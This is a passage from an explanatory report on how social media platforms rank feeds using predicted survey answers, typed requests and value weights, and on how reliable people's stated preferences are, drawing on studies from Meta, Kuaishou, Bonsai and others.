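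Bakhshi and colleagues calibrated two cut-offs for a video's predicted probability, p. A video with p above 0.76 receives a fixed bonus, α. A video with p below 0.38 loses β × (0.38 − p), so the penalty grows as p falls. Predictions between the cut-offs don't change the score. With invented values of 0.05 for α and 0.5 for β, predictions of 0.77 and 0.95 would both add 0.05 points, a prediction of 0.60 would change nothing, and a prediction of 0.10 would subtract 0.14.

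The upper cut-off was chosen so that 80% of the videos above it would actually get a positive answer. The target for the lower cut-off was 60% negative answers among the videos below it, so about 40% of demotions would be mistakes by the user's own account. Graded penalties reduce the effect of these mistakes, because a video just below the lower cut-off gets almost no penalty.

### Meta's survey model for Facebook Reels

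Meta described one such system, the User True Interest Survey (UTIS) model, in January 2026. Each day, Meta surveys users in a random share of viewing sessions, asking how well the video they just watched matched their interests, on a scale from 1 to 5. It weights the answers to correct for sampling and nonresponse, then converts them to yes or no. A small model that Meta calls a "Perception Layer" predicts the probability of a match from the main ranking model's predictions and new features describing the user and the video.

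Before this, Facebook inferred users' interests with a rule based on their past engagement with fixed clusters of content. That reliance on past engagement made the rule prone to a feedback loop, according to the abstract of a paper on UTIS by Lv, Hogg and others in the *Wednesday Poster Session* programme of ACM RecSys, a 2025 conference on recommender systems. Someone whose feed is full of cooking videos will watch a few of them, the rule will record an interest in cooking, and the feed will add more.

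Meta compared the rule and the model against users' survey answers.

| Measure | What it means | Old rule | UTIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all verdicts, match or no match, that were right | 59.5% | 71.5% |
| Precision | Share of predicted matches that users confirmed | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall | Share of real matches that the system found | 45.4% | 66.1% |

Precision rose by 15 points from the old rule to the new model, and accuracy rose by 12. Social Media Today reported that alignment with users' true interests had risen from 48.3% to more than 70%, but this apparent gain of 23 points comes from comparing the old rule's precision with the new model's accuracy.

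If Meta calculated all three measures from the same answers, both columns imply that users reported a match for about 39% of the videos. Out of 1,000 videos, the old rule would have picked 369, of which 178 would have been matches. UTIS would pick 411, of which 260 would be matches. A rule that always predicted "no match" would be 61% accurate, slightly better than the rule Facebook had been using. So the old rule was very poor. UTIS is clearly better, but more than a third of the videos it picks are still not matches.

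Meta uses the model at two points in ranking. Its prediction enters the final formula, which gives likely matches what Meta calls a modest boost and lowers unlikely ones. Earlier, when the system gathers candidates, UTIS predictions help rebuild the profile of a user's interests and also serve as training labels for the models that search for videos. This earlier use may matter more than it seems, because the final formula can only reorder videos that survived the first stages. If those stages select for engagement alone, few good matches may be left to promote. But a search model trained on predicted answers will inherit the errors in those predictions.

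In live tests with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ones fell by 6.84%. Total engagement rose by 5.2%, and violations of Facebook's content rules fell by 0.34%. The better ratings are good evidence that the predictions carry over to real feeds, but weaker evidence of wider benefit, because Meta trained the model on the same kind of survey answer. Meta also reports higher retention but gives no figure, and its post includes no margins of error.

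Meta has since applied the approach to people as well as posts. Its paper *Friend Bubbles* (2026) describes two models that estimate which friends a Reels viewer feels closest to, one based on survey answers and the other on interactions on the platform.

### A question about coming back

Bakhshi and colleagues, who also work at Meta, wanted a question that would better predict retention. They asked how likely users were to return for more videos like the one shown, rather than asking about the video itself. They drew on a psychological theory that people's intentions predict their behavior well. Eight people discussed the question in interviews, and most of them reliably distinguished it from questions about interest or value.

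Between December 2024 and January 2025, the team collected 63,708 answers to this question in 18 countries, along with 58,872 about interests and 76,263 about whether a video was worth the user's time. Answers to the new question, averaged by type of content, correlated at 0.63 with "worth your time" and 0.58 with interest, so the questions overlap but aren't interchangeable. The new question was closer to "worth your time" for practical content such as DIY videos, and closer to interest for celebrities, technology and fashion.

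The main test was predicting whether someone would come back the next day and watch more than a minimal number of videos. A baseline model used 28 days of behaviour, the current day's activity and details of the video. The researchers then added one survey answer.

| Model | Accuracy, all users | Accuracy, users with little history |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 78.0% | 73.0% |
| With intention to return | **83.0%** | **76.0%** |
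| With "worth your time" | 78.0% | 73.2% |
| With interest | 78.2% | 73.1% |

Only the question about returning made a significant difference. A gain of five points from one answer about one video is large, given how much information the baseline already had. It suggests that people know things about their plans that their past clicks don't show.

The interest question, which UTIS relies on, added almost nothing here, yet Meta says that UTIS raised retention. Both findings can be true because an answer can predict who will return without showing what makes them return. Someone about to go on holiday may truthfully say they are "very unlikely" to return, even after an excellent video. Showing people more of what interests them may bring them back slightly more often, even if one answer about interest does little to predict whether they will return tomorrow. Only an experiment that changes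 the feed can establish what causes people to return.

Bakhshi and colleagues ran one for 14 days, using the bonus and penalty described above.

| Outcome | Change | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions per user | +0.030% | ±0.026 |
| Like rate | +0.169% | ±0.100 |
| Skip rate | −0.188% | ±0.085 |
| Reported content | −1.36% | ±0.11 |
| Negative feedback | −1.527% | ±0.095 |
| "Not interested" | −2.6% | ±1.3 |

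For someone who opens the app ten times a day, 0.03% more sessions means about one extra visit a year. A company with billions of users will care about that, but given the margin of error, the true increase could be almost zero. The fall in complaints is far larger and more certain. Judged by these results, the model's clearest achievement was removing some videos that people actively disliked.

In their earlier preprint, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) presented the question as a guide to long-term intentions. In the published version, they caution that next-day predictions and a two-week test do not establish any longer-run value to users. They also acknowledge that a question about one recommendation misses the rest of the session.

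A more basic difficulty is that the question asks people to predict their behaviour rather than say whether they approve of it. The party guest in Kleinberg and colleagues' example could honestly answer "very likely" about the potato chips without approving of eating them, although many people who expect to return will also be glad to.

### What weak prediction costs

Good questions and careful weights help little if the model predicts the answers badly. One platform at the workshop reported that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with real answers, though better results were possible in some cases.

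The cost is easy to estimate if we assume that predictions and real answers both follow the bell-shaped normal distribution and are related in a straight line. Suppose that a platform ranks a pool of posts by predicted answer alone and shows the top tenth, such as 10 out of 100. In a large pool, the top tenth of a normal distribution lies on average 1.755 SD above the mean, so

Gain in stated value = correlation × 1.755 SD

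| Correlation with real answers | Gain over a random choice | How many of the 10 chosen are among the user's real top 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.35 SD | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 SD | 3.2 |
| 1 | 1.75 SD | 10 |

With exactly 100 posts, the gain is 0.35 SD at a correlation of 0.2 and 0.87 SD at 0.5. At 0.2, the platform gets a fifth of the possible benefit and misses most of the user's favourites. This is still worth having, because a gain of 0.35 SD on every visit is larger than most of the effects Milli and colleagues measured when they compared Twitter's two timelines, though the scales differ.

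The gain rises to about 0.53 SD if the platform chooses 10 posts from a larger pool of 1,000 at the same correlation, because it can be more selective. But the real gain may be smaller, for two reasons. Some people give high ratings to everything, and a model can raise its overall correlation by learning who they are, which doesn't help it order the posts in one person's feed. Several platforms at the workshop also found that the same model's performance varied by subject, for example between cats and politics. The correlation could average 0.2 overall but be much lower for the posts where stated and revealed preferences differ most.

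Weak prediction also makes the survey term easily outweighed by the other terms in the ranking function. A calibrated model with little predictive power keeps its predictions close to the average. In the example of posts A and B, the predicted answers were 0.8 apart. If a weaker model narrowed that gap to 0.2, the survey weight would have to exceed 2.2, instead of 0.55, for B to overtake A. If a company kept the old weight, adding the survey would not change the order of the two posts.

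Collecting more answers should help, particularly for the subjects on which the model does worst. But some of the error comes from people answering inconsistently, and no model can predict the random part of an answer.

### Which surveys the companies keep

A survey prediction enters at the ranking function, the lowest of Cunningham and colleagues' four levels, and whether it stays there depends on the levels above. Meta says every use of UTIS it tried improved its highest-priority retention measures. Yu and colleagues justify TikTok's satisfaction survey partly on the grounds that the share of "like" answers correlates strongly with the number of daily users. Several platforms at the workshop had at least one survey model that tracked long-term retention, but they said some surveys didn't, depending on the wording and how they measured retention.

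Kuaishou's seven-day live test, on 5.1% of its main traffic, shows what passes this filter. In one of the two parts of the service that Li and colleagues studied, satisfied answers rose by 0.93% and dissatisfied ones fell by 0.65%. Watch time rose by 0.56%, and a seven-day retention measure by 0.04%. The company therefore didn't have to choose between satisfaction and viewing. Li and colleagues had also checked beforehand that satisfied users watched and interacted more than usual, and took this as evidence that the survey was valid. It is reasonable to expect some agreement with behaviour, but a survey that sharply contradicted behaviour would have looked invalid on this check, even though the company could have learned the most from it.

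A hypothetical company tests two survey questions by ranking a feed on the answers to each. The first asks whether users expect to come back, and its feed raises satisfaction slightly and sessions by 0.03%. The second asks whether they would rather have spent the last ten minutes on something else. Users like its feed much better but leave sooner, so sessions fall by 2%. If the company launches only what raises retention, it will keep the first question and drop the second, even though it asked both in good faith and the second did more for users. After many such choices, the remaining questions will be those whose answers agree with retention. The ranking then optimises retention through survey answers, and gives users what they want only where that also improves retention.

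They often do coincide. Users in Bakhshi and colleagues' experiment reported fewer videos and pressed "not interested" less, which is a real improvement whatever the company's motive was. TikTok's survey model likewise cut reports by 1.75% and dislikes by 2.57% after its launch. Using surveys can also bring benefits that the questions don't cover. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%, according to a leaked document that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

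A company can also select survey questions for something other than retention. In 2020 Facebook asked users whether a kind of post was "good for the world", a question about other people's interests as well as the viewer's. Former employees have said that the company picked that wording because the answers correlated with its other measures of misinformation. If so, Facebook first decided what to demote and then looked for a question whose answers would support that decision.

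## Can people tell a feed in their own words what to show?

People can now do this to some extent. Between late 2025 and October 2026, Meta gave users of Instagram, Threads and Facebook several ways to state what they want to see. Unlike surveys, these controls are always available, and they let users ask for things the feed has never offered.

### The controls of 2025 and 2026

Instagram began testing Your Algorithm in October 2025 on Reels, its short videos. It extended the tool to the Explore page in April 2026 and to the main feed in June, according to Social Media Today. The tool opens with a list of topics that Instagram has inferred from the user's activity. Users can remove topics, add others and say what they want less of. At the start of 2026 they could also name three top interests for the year, but they could not ask for fewer advertisements, as Engadget's *Instagram wants you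 to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026* reports. The tool handles only topics so far, though Instagram is working to add people, moods and types of content, according to Punto Informatico's *Instagram*.

Threads users had been jokingly addressing posts to the algorithm, and Meta turned the habit into a feature called Dear Algo, which it describes in *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026). A user writes a public post that begins "Dear Algo" and says what they want more or less of. The request changes their feed for three days, and anyone who reposts it gets the same change. The Indian Express reports that a later version, Your Algo, accepts private requests that last from one day to one week.

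These time limits suit someone who wants more posts during a basketball game, or no spoilers for a television series. Someone with a lasting preference would have to make about 120 Dear Algo requests a year, or 52 at Your Algo's longest setting. The effect of a request for more of something may last beyond the limit. In Technology Magazine's *How Meta's Dear Algo Makes 'Your Algorithm Work For You'*, Connor Hayes, the head of Threads, says that engaging with many of the requested posts should lead the main algorithm to keep showing them. The effect of a request for less probably fades more completely, because the request produces no new clicks and the user's old record is still there when the request expires.

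The newest tool is Facebook's, also called Your Algorithm, which Meta announced on October 13, 2026, according to ETV Bharat's *'Your Algorithm'* (2026). Users can list topics for Feed and Reels. After pressing "Interested" or "Not interested" on a post, they can also explain in their own words what they want more or less of. *Tired of AI slop?* (Kumari, 2026) gives the example of someone who wants more smartphone reviews but fewer promotional videos, which they could not say with a single button.

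| Control | What the user can state | How long it lasts | What Meta says about the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram: Your Algorithm | Topics to see more or less of | A standing list that the user can edit | Choices influence later ranking |
| Threads: Dear Algo | A public request | Three days | The feed changes, ideally within minutes, and requested posts carry a label |
| Threads: Your Algo | A private request | One day to one week | The feed shows more or less of the topic |
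| Facebook: Your Algorithm | Topics, and written comments on posts | No period given | Recommendations change within the same session |

Meta gives little detail about how much a request counts. Instagram says users' choices influence how it ranks later videos, according to The Keyword's *Instagram expands Reels algorithm controls to all English-speaking users*. Meta says Facebook combines the user's text with everything it already understands about what they enjoy. PPC Land reports in *meta lets threads users boss the algorithm around for three days* that Meta did not disclose how it weighs Dear Algo requests against other signals, or what happens when two requests conflict.

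Other companies are moving in the same direction. In September 2025, Elon Musk promised that by December at the latest, X users would be able to adjust their feeds by asking its chatbot, Grok, according to Leech's *How to train your algorithm*. The ranking formula that X published in 2026 has no term for such a request, although a request could take effect at another stage. As of January 2026, YouTube was testing a chatbot that accepts typed requests for videos, in English and on desktop computers in the United States. Bluesky lets users choose among many feeds, including ones that other users have built. By contrast, TikTok's For You feed emerges mainly from what people do rather than what they ask for, according to *Bonsai* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2025).

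### How a sentence becomes a ranking

Bonsai is a research system that builds Bluesky feeds from written descriptions, such as a request for new research on quantum computing and no job advertisements. Its designers have published each step of the process.

1. A language model turns the sentence into a plan: a list of sources, such as accounts, search terms and existing feeds, and instructions about what to include or limit. The user can edit both.
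2. The system fetches posts from the past 96 hours, up to 100 from each source.
3. The model reads each post, including any images, and scores it from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the instructions. A post the user strongly prefers gets 8 to 10. The system drops any post that scores 0.
4. The system ranks the remaining posts by relevance, recency and popularity, in proportions the user chooses from four presets.

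The last step uses a weighted Borda count, a voting method that awards points by rank. In the invented example below, the first of three posts on a measure gets 2 points, the second gets 1 and the last gets 0.

| | Relevance | Recency | Popularity | Total with weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 | Total with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New research paper | 2 | 0 | 0 | **1.2** | 0.67 |
| Conference news | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
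| Physicist's joke | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.8 | **1.33** |

The same request can rank posts in opposite orders, depending on how much weight relevance gets. Bonsai measures popularity as likes plus three times the reposts plus twice the replies, so other people's engagement can still shape a feed built from written intentions, but the user sees and chooses how much it counts.

On a large platform, the company would decide how much a user's request counts. The simplest method would be to score how well each item matches the request and add that score to the ranking function as one more weighted term, like a predicted survey answer. Suppose a football clip has an existing score of 0.60 and a gardening video has 0.40. The user asks for less football, so the clip's match is −1 and the gardening video's is 0. If the weight is 0.1, the clip falls to 0.50 and stays on top. If the weight is 0.3, it falls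 to 0.30 and the gardening video ranks first. The request is the same and is interpreted correctly in both cases, so the different result comes only from the weight. A request for more gardening would have no effect if the earlier stages had gathered no gardening videos to rank.

### What people find hard to put into words

El Malki and colleagues gave Bonsai to 15 Bluesky users, all but one of them academics, for a median of 11 days in July and August 2025. The participants built 36 feeds, 15 of which included instructions to filter something out. Seven annotators then each checked 60 posts from randomly selected feeds against the users' instructions. They judged 70% of the posts relevant and 16% irrelevant, and judged that the system should have excluded another 7%.

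Some participants liked separating what they wanted from how they behaved. One could like or answer a post without worrying that the feed would fill with similar ones. Another wanted to see researchers' posts about their work but not about their politics, which they couldn't do by following or muting whole accounts. Those who had used rule-based tools found Bonsai much quicker to set up.

Others struggled to say what they meant. One participant could not describe a kind of post he disliked, in which people recommended tools without quite advertising them. Another found it hard to describe her own sense of humour. People also had wishes they could express but didn't like to. One participant wanted to see less about a political conflict for the sake of their mental health. They could have asked for this with a click without discomfort, but felt it was wrong to write it down when others had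 to live through the conflict.

People can also type requests that the system cannot meet, because a text box doesn't show the available options as a menu would. One participant asked for people near him and for accounts followed by the people he followed. Bonsai had no location data and no way to suggest accounts from his network, but it built a feed anyway, and he found it overwhelming.

Four participants worked hard to improve their first feed and thought the effort worthwhile. Five made few changes because the feed was good enough. The other six were disappointed and either gave up or started a new one. The participants were volunteers who received $50, so ordinary users would probably be less patient.

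### Ranking by basic human values

A platform could instead offer people a fixed set of terms to choose from. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) uses 19 basic values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. Epstein and colleagues used the same kind of list to compare users' values with X's feed. Schwartz arranges the values in a circle, with compatible values side by side and competing ones, such as caring and achievement, opposite each other.

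GPT-4o reads each post's text, images and links and labels how strongly it expresses every value, from 0 to 6. The user gives each value a weight between −1 (show less) and 1 (show more). The system then calculates

Score = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w₁₉v₁₉

where each v is a label and each w is the user's weight for that value. In this invented example, a user gives caring a weight of 1, equality 0.5, power −1 and everything else 0.

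| Post | Caring | Equality | Power | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal for flood victims | 5 | 2 | 0 | **6** |
| Photo of a sandwich | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Joke at a sick man's expense | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Politician's promise to protect the poor and crush a rival | 2 | 4 | 5 | −1 |

Posts that have nothing to do with a value and posts that contradict it both get a label of 0. The photo and the cruel joke therefore tie, and since the system breaks ties by X's original order, the joke comes first if X ranked it higher. Asking for more caring moves up posts that express it, but doesn't push posts that mock it below unrelated ones. The sum also can't express a conditional wish, such as for caring only in political posts. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest that written requests could express such wishes better.

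GPT-4o labels the values in a post about as well as a person does. On 4,562 posts, its labels differed from the average human label by 0.95 points on a seven-level scale, while individual annotators differed from the average of the others by 1.07. Both differences are large, which reflects how much people disagree about the values in a post.

In the first of two experiments, 141 American users of X completed a 57-question survey about their values in March 2025. The researchers collected roughly 270 posts from each person's For You feed and ranked them by one of that person's top values. Participants then saw the top 20 posts from this ranking beside the top 20 in X's order, without labels, and chose which feed contained more of the value. Each participant did this for up to four values. Participants chose correctly in 76.1% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. Assuming they guessed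 whenever they could not tell, they recognised the value-ranked feed about half the time. They did well with caring (89.7%) and universal concern, or equality (89.1%), but not with avoiding upsetting others (47.1%).

In the second experiment, in July 2025, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. Depending on their group, they could move up to one, two, three, four, five or all 19. Those who moved one slider recognised their feed in 72.6% of trials, compared with 61.5% for those who moved more than one. After the same correction for guessing, the rates are about 45% and 23%. Moving still more sliders did not lower the rate much further. So most people who combined several values could not reliably see the effect of their settings, which makes those settings hard to correct.

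Among the 47 people who could move every slider, the settings correlated moderately (0.39) with their questionnaire values. Their feeds gained more posts about other people's welfare than about status or success. In this sample, asking people what they wanted also favoured content that sounds prosocial, although some participants may have set the sliders to match the person they would like to be.

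The order of the resulting feeds was almost unrelated to X's, with an average rank correlation of 0.06. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that current algorithms do not reflect the values users want to see. The low correlation is not enough to support that conclusion, because sorting the posts alphabetically would probably also give a correlation near zero. The experiments show that people can recognise a feed ranked by their values, at least when it is ranked by only one value. The experiments did not test whether people would rather use such a feed, and X's own algorithm had already selected every post.

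### How many people use controls?

At most of the platforms in the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues reported on, no more than a few percent of users used any ranking control other than following accounts. Research at Twitter in 2022 put the share of users who opted out of the algorithmic feed at between one and ten percent. Meta's internal documents, quoted in a lawsuit by Massachusetts, described young users who rarely changed their settings and found it overwhelming to try.

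Defaults strongly affect which settings people use. According to one of these documents, from 2021, only 0.72% of people hid the like counts on posts when they had to switch the feature on. When Meta hid the counts by default, 35% left them hidden. The low opt-in rate therefore didn't mean that almost everyone wanted to see the counts.

The second figure also implies that about 65% of people switched the counts back on, so most people can use a setting when they notice its effect. They may have seen right away that the counts were missing, or Meta may have told them about the change. But when ranking leaves thoughtful articles out of a feed, people see a full screen of other posts, and nothing prompts them to look for a setting.

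One platform at the workshop raised participation as much as tenfold with prompts and better placement. Instagram seems to be trying something similar. Adam Mosseri, who runs it, has shown prototypes that open the Your Algorithm setting when users pull down on the feed or swipe up on a Reel, according to The Next Web's *Instagram wants to make algorithm customisation a core part of the app* (2026). If 1% of users had found the setting before, a tenfold increase would bring that to 10%, and the other 90% would still get whatever Instagram inferred from their behaviour.

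More people might use feed controls if they could ask for things that no menu lists. Some workshop participants expected this, but others doubted that people who rarely press a button would write full sentences. Bonsai supports both views, since writing made it easier to start a feed but people still had to work to maintain it. Meta's announcements of Dear Algo and Facebook's Your Algorithm give no usage figures, so outsiders cannot yet tell whether people use its text boxes more than its old menus.

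A rarely used control can still improve the feed for others. At Facebook, people used negative reactions only about 0.5% as often as positive ones. In a 2022 analysis, the company used sparse feedback, such as clicks on the "X" in a post's corner, to predict what people would dislike, and added the prediction to its ranking. "Worth your time" ratings rose by 3.3%, and viral inflammatory content fell by 8 to 10%. Typed requests could train a model in the same way, and would also include people's reasons. But the people who write them would be unusual, and some may be trying to influence what others see.

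### Do the controls steer the feed or only reassure?

Social Media Today predicts that people will ask for control and then not use it, because letting the app learn from their behaviour is more convenient. On this view, Instagram's tool works mainly as reassurance. Meta's gains in engagement come from its recommendations, so letting people edit them is safe for Meta only if few do. An earlier Social Media Today article referred to "at least the illusion" of influence. EMARKETER's *Instagram’s Your Algorithm gives users more feed control, raising stakes for advertisers* warns that the ranking system might still make most of the decisions, and that some users may see the tool as a way to collect more data about them.

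Mosseri says users have lost some control over their feeds. Following accounts once shaped the feed, but it "quietly stopped working" as recommendations took over. He thinks people feel uneasy partly because they don't feel in control of the experience. He says older ranking models were too hard to interpret for users to edit, whereas language models can describe what the system has inferred in words that people can understand and change. He also says that giving people this power is in the company's interest, which is plausible because Facebook's engagement rose when it used survey answers to match videos to people's interests.

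Many users want something simpler. One of the top comments under Mosseri's post, quoted in PetaPixel's *Instagram Wants to Expand ‘Your Algorithm’ That Curates Your Feed* (2026), asked Instagram to show people the accounts they follow. Mosseri responds to such requests by saying that engagement can fall by half and satisfaction drops sharply on a chronological feed, according to Constantin's *Instagram’s head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm* (2026). If that describes people whom Instagram moved to such a feed, it is a good reason not to make it everyone's default, but a weaker reason to hide the option from people who would choose it and may be happier with it than the average user.

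Meta could measure part of what it and its critics disagree about. It could randomly ignore a small share of requests for a few days, then ask everyone who had made a request whether their feed had changed as they wished. If the people whose requests Meta ignored said yes nearly as often as the others, the control would mostly be reassuring users. If they said yes much less often, the control would be steering the feed, at least for the people who use it.

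## How accurate is a stated preference?

A survey answer, a rating and a typed request each record what a person said at one moment, and the same person may answer differently next time. In one public dataset, a participant rated a chatbot's standard reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) uses such cases to question reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains chatbots on people's ratings. Preference models for feeds also rely on people having a preference before they answer and on the question capturing it.

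### The question and the scale

A company can change the answers it gets by changing a few words of a question. Several participants in the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe found significant differences between answers to "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" They also found that people answer differently when asked whether a post makes them angry than when asked whether it would make people angry.

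Much of this difference is between answers that are both accurate. A user can enjoy a cruel joke and also think the world would be better without it.

People can also understand the same words differently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one person may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. "Worth your time" is also ambiguous, since one user may count only videos that taught them something while another counts anything relaxing. Both could answer consistently, so asking them again would not reveal the difference.

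The best remedy is to ask people how they understood the question. When Bakhshi and colleagues tested their question about returning to the platform, they asked eight people what it meant, which content they had in mind, how they chose a rating and whether the options were easy to use. All eight lived in the United States, but the survey ran in 18 countries. The team checked its translations by translating them back, which can catch a wrong word but can't show that people in each country understand the question the same way.

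Even wordings with nearly the same meaning can produce different answers. Ghafouri and colleagues studied PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate the harmfulness of chatbot requests from 0 to 100. For three pairs of requests that the researchers considered equivalent, the same person's two scores were within 15 points in 71% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 17%. One person rated two requests for a way around a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and gave one 100 and the other 0. The percentages are rough because they come from only three pairs, and the paired requests differed in some details that a careful rater might have weighed. A platform could run the same check by asking a small random share of users two versions of its question.

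The answer options also cause problems. Workshop participants said it is hard to get anything other than a 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. "Worth your time" is such a low bar that a decent recipe and the best video of the month can both get the top answer. YouTube dealt with this by using mostly superlatives: "not good", "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding". This makes it easier to distinguish the recipe from the best video, but "good" is now the second-lowest answer, so the company has to decide again which answers count as positive.

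Bunched answers can also look more consistent than they are. If people choose 5 for 90% of videos and 4 for the rest at random, any two answers will match 82% of the time, even though the ratings contain no information about the videos. For similar reasons, a high satisfaction score means little without a comparison. In *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (2026), over 80% of users said that a language model's description of their interests matched their viewing "very" or "extremely" closely. The researchers ran a second survey that compared these descriptions with topics produced by an older method.

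Another way to avoid bunching is to ask which of two posts a person prefers. But the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed in 1971 that people may choose A over B and still rate B higher, so changing the format replaces some distortions with others.

### Pressure, fatigue, mood and memory

Some people give the answer they think sounds respectable. Asking whether a post would make "people" angry is one remedy, since users don't have to admit to being angry themselves. But their answers then depend on what they believe about others, which may be wrong. An indirect question is therefore better suited to estimating a post's likely effects than to learning what a particular user would like to see.

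People also answer when they have no opinion, out of politeness or to avoid seeming ignorant. Ghafouri and colleagues cite research that found surveys get very different results when they add an "I don't know" option. Kuaishou's "uncertain" option and the skip button in Bakhshi and colleagues' survey let users decline to give an opinion. A platform that forces a choice will collect more answers, but some of the extra ones will be guesses.

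Fatigue may matter less than expected, at least in short studies. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) compared people's ratings of text and audio. Participants got faster as they went on, which the researchers attributed to practice, but their ratings stayed stable. Someone interrupted while scrolling may try less hard than a volunteer in an experiment, so a platform should still ask one question at a time and occasionally repeat an item to catch careless answers. Ghafouri and colleagues found one such answer, from a person who rated a chatbot reply 47 and later 1, when the reply only repeated the user's words. But carelessness cannot explain all the inconsistencies, because some remained among people who passed attention checks.

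People's answers also depend on when they are asked. One person rated the same neutral reply about whether the musician Kanye West is a good role model 87 and then 54. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that the reply may have seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. They draw on the political scientist John Zaller, who argued that people hold a mixture of considerations about an issue and answer from whichever ones come to mind. Mood could also change the answer. A report about redundancies may seem valuable on most days but unbearable on the day the reader loses a job. The remedy is to ask on different days and average the answers, so that a single day's answer doesn't determine what a person sees.

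Asking later lets passing moods fade, but it also gives people time to forget. Bakhshi and colleagues therefore asked their question straight after the video and showed a thumbnail that users could play again. Other surveys rely heavily on memory. Some platforms ask about a user's last session when the next one begins, and Meta has asked people about bad experiences over the previous seven days. A user may remember one quarrel from that week and forget forty pleasant posts. Showing the item again helps, although someone who rewatches a video is partly judging the new viewing. It also helps to ask first whether the person remembers the item, as the researchers did before asking users about their described interests.

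### Reliability and its ceiling

Test-retest reliability measures how far people give the same answer twice. Researchers ask the same question about the same items on two occasions and calculate the correlation between the two sets of answers. In the simplest model,

Answer = stable preference + random error

Reliability = variance of stable preferences ÷ variance of answers

where variance is the square of the standard deviation. A reliability of 0.6 means that 60% of the variation in answers comes from stable preferences and 40% from chance. Even a model that knew every stable preference perfectly could not predict the chance part, so

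Highest possible correlation with a single answer = √reliability

For a reliability of 0.6, this ceiling is about 0.77. Averaging several answers from the same person raises the ceiling, because random errors partly cancel out. The reliability of an average of k answers is k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r), where r is the reliability of one answer.

| Reliability of one answer | Ceiling against one answer | Ceiling against the average of three answers |
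|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| 0.6 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| 0.8 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

Recommender systems researchers were working on this problem by 2009, when Amatriain, Pujol and colleagues proposed in *Rate it again*, an ACM RecSys paper, that users rate items a second time to reduce noise before a system learns from the ratings. The group measured inconsistency in film ratings as a root-mean-square error, which gives large differences extra weight, and found values from 0.56 to 0.82. *Estimating the Magic Barrier of Recommender Systems* defines the "magic barrier" as the lowest error that any algorithm can be expected to reach, and describes a study that estimated it on a commercial film site.

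The ceiling shows how much of a model's error comes from the model rather than from unreliable answers. The workshop platform's predictions had a correlation of about 0.2 with real answers. If those answers had a reliability of 0.6, the model reached about a quarter of the ceiling, and better modelling could help a lot. If their reliability was only 0.1, the ceiling would be 0.32, and the company should improve its question first. The company can only find out which case applies by asking some users the question again.

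The calculated ceiling on accuracy assumes that errors are random. Someone who always exaggerates their love of documentaries gives consistent answers, and a model can learn the exaggeration. A model can also exceed the ceiling by learning that people give lower ratings late at night, although it would be learning about tiredness rather than lasting taste. When people are asked the same question twice, some may repeat the answer they remember, which makes the question look more reliable than it is, while changes in taste make it look less reliable.

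Asking the same question a third time helps separate changing tastes from random error. Suppose answers a month apart correlate at 0.54 and answers two months apart at 0.486. If errors are independent and tastes drift at a steady rate, the reliability is 0.54 × 0.54 ÷ 0.486 = 0.6. Random error lowers both correlations equally, so the drop from 0.54 to 0.486 reflects real change.

Ghafouri and colleagues recently analyzed 683 pairs of nearly identical items in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies. In 20% of pairs, the same person's two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. The researchers also report that the median participant was inconsistent on 56% of their pairs. That figure is probably so much higher because participants with very few pairs pushed the median up, so the 20% is a safer guide to how often answers changed.

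Inconsistent raters may also lean in one direction. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of participants gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average, and removing the most inconsistent people reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. The scale may explain part of this link, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Discarding the least consistent users would therefore be risky for a platform, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether it would produce better models.

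Companies sometimes average different people's answers. According to *Same Words, Different Judgments*, moderately reliable ratings of audio required three or four raters per item, and good reliability required about nine times the usual cost. The formula above gives the same result if one rater has a reliability of 0.25 and "moderate" and "good" mean 0.5 and 0.75. Averaging across people is useful for a quality metric, but it does not clarify any one person's taste, because it removes real differences along with the errors.

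### Preferences that begin with the question

The error model assumes that a stable preference exists, which psychologists have doubted for decades. The political scientist Philip Converse found in 1964 that people's answers on several issues were barely related from one time to another, and concluded that many people had no attitude to measure. Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it, using whatever considerations seem relevant. In an example from Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people choose differently when told a treatment has a "90% survival rate" than when told it has a "10% mortality rate".

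Ghafouri and colleagues divide answers into genuine preferences, preferences constructed on the spot, products of faulty measurement, and "non-attitudes", where the person has no preference. They classified 44 cases in which someone had given clearly different scores to identical chatbot replies. They judged 57% to be non-attitudes, like the ratings of the reply to "Hello", and 32% to be constructed preferences. These percentages cover only inconsistent answers, and the researchers assigned the categories by interpreting the content, so we can't infer from them how common non-attitudes are overall.

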